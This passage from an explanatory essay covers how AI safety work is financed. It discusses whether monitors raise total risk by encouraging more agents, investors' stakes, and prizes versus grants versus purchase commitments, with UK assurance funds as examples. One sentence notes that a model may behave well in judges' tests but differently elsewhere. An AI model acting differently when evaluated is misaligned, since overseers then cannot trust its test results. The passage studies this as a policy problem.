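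Another objection is that even tools that work could increase total risk by encouraging companies to use more AI. Suppose a monitor halves the yearly chance that an AI agent causes serious harm, from 2% to 1%. If the company then feels safe enough to run 30 agents instead of 10, the expected number of serious incidents rises from 0.2 to 0.3 a year. The company may still benefit from the extra agents' work, but outsiders face more risk. When a reader raised a version of this concern, Hobbhahn replied that monitors would probably make commercial AI somewhat more useful but were unlikely to speed up the most advanced systems. This reply addresses the concern about faster development better than the one about wider use.

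Several advocates of commercial safety work have invested in it. Apollo's investors include Juniper Ventures, which produced the $276 billion market forecast, and SAIF, a fund that Geoff Ralston started after running the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. SAIF also backs AIUC, which insures AI agents. Because Ralston has a financial stake in this market, his concessions about its limits are more informative than his enthusiasm for it. He argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety has to become profitable to spread widely, but also that some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI systems that threaten human survival, are unlikely to be solved by profit-driven work alone and need public investment.

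Hobbhahn and Ralston agree with their critics that no customer will ever pay for some important work. They disagree mainly about whether a company can sell monitoring or red teaming for years without neglecting the rarer dangers it was founded to reduce. Very few companies have tried for long enough to settle the question.

### Paying for what buyers won't

Governments and donors can pay for the missing work with grants, which fund research in advance, or with prizes and milestone payments, which a team receives only after meeting a stated goal. They can also make an advance purchase commitment, promising to buy a product that does not exist yet, or to pay part of its price.

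Suppose a team could build a new auditing tool for £2 million, with a 25% chance of success, and would sell £3 million of it if it worked. Its expected sales are £750,000, so it would lose £1.25 million on average and won't start. A £5 million prize for a working tool would raise the team's expected income to £2 million, so it would break even. The government would pay £1.25 million on average, the same as a grant that covered the expected loss.

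The prize has two advantages over that grant. The government pays nothing if the tool fails, and a team that privately thinks it has a 5% chance of success won't enter, although it might well apply for a grant. But a team has to raise the £2 million before it can win anything, which favours companies that already have money.

A purchase commitment suits products that work but mostly benefit people other than the buyer. If a government paid $16,000 towards each of the first 500 audits like the bank's, each bank would pay $24,000 for $25,000 of benefit and would have a reason to buy. The audits would cost $20 million, including the $8 million subsidy but excluding staff time, and would prevent $50 million of expected losses. If the auditors did superficial work that cut the risk by only a tenth, the audits would prevent $10 million of losses. The funder would therefore need to inspect the auditors'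 work, as any other buyer would.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed in July 2024 that the British government put £50 million into payments for results, partly matched by private donors, and £10 million into seed grants for early-stage ideas. They cited a NASA competition for lunar landers, whose $2 million in prizes led to $20 million of investment, and a purchase commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. They also wanted a study of which kind of payment suited which technology. To give developers customers after the prizes ran out, they wanted a three-year plan for mandatory standards.

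One of their suggestions was a £10 million prize for techniques that let a developer prove something about a model without revealing its secrets, for example that its training data contained no sensitive information. Such techniques suit a prize because judges can check a proof. They would also ease developers' worries about showing outsiders their models.

Alignment is much harder to reward with prizes. Judges can easily tell whether a lander has touched down, but a model that behaves well in their tests may behave differently elsewhere, and £10 million would give teams a strong incentive to train for the tests. Grants are probably better for work whose success nobody can yet measure. By 2024 Britain's research agency ARIA had already committed £59 million to such work, through a programme on mathematical guarantees of AI safety. That was more than the total proposed for prizes and other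 payments for results.

The UK government then chose grants for assurance too. In September 2025 it announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, focused on highly capable AI systems, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). That is close to the £10 million Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted for seed grants, but it isn't a substitute for the £50 million. The government also set up a £5 million Challenge Fund at its AI Security Institute for open questions such as how to keep critical systems from failing, with grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant.

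The two funds total £16 million (about $21 million). GeekWire's estimate for Protect AI alone was more than 20 times that. Public money on this scale can support tools that have no buyer yet, but it isn't enough to compete with the security industry for people who could work on either those tools or security products.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls for funding assessments independently, so that auditors don't depend on the companies they examine. The British fund pays to develop assurance methods, which is different from paying for regular audits.

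The fund's support for pilots is the closest it comes to a purchase commitment. According to the OECD, the government is considering paying for trials of new assurance tools alongside new AI systems at its AI Adoption Hubs. A pilot would give a small supplier its first customer and some evidence of what its tool can do. Unlike an advance commitment, a pilot wouldn't guarantee sales after the trial.
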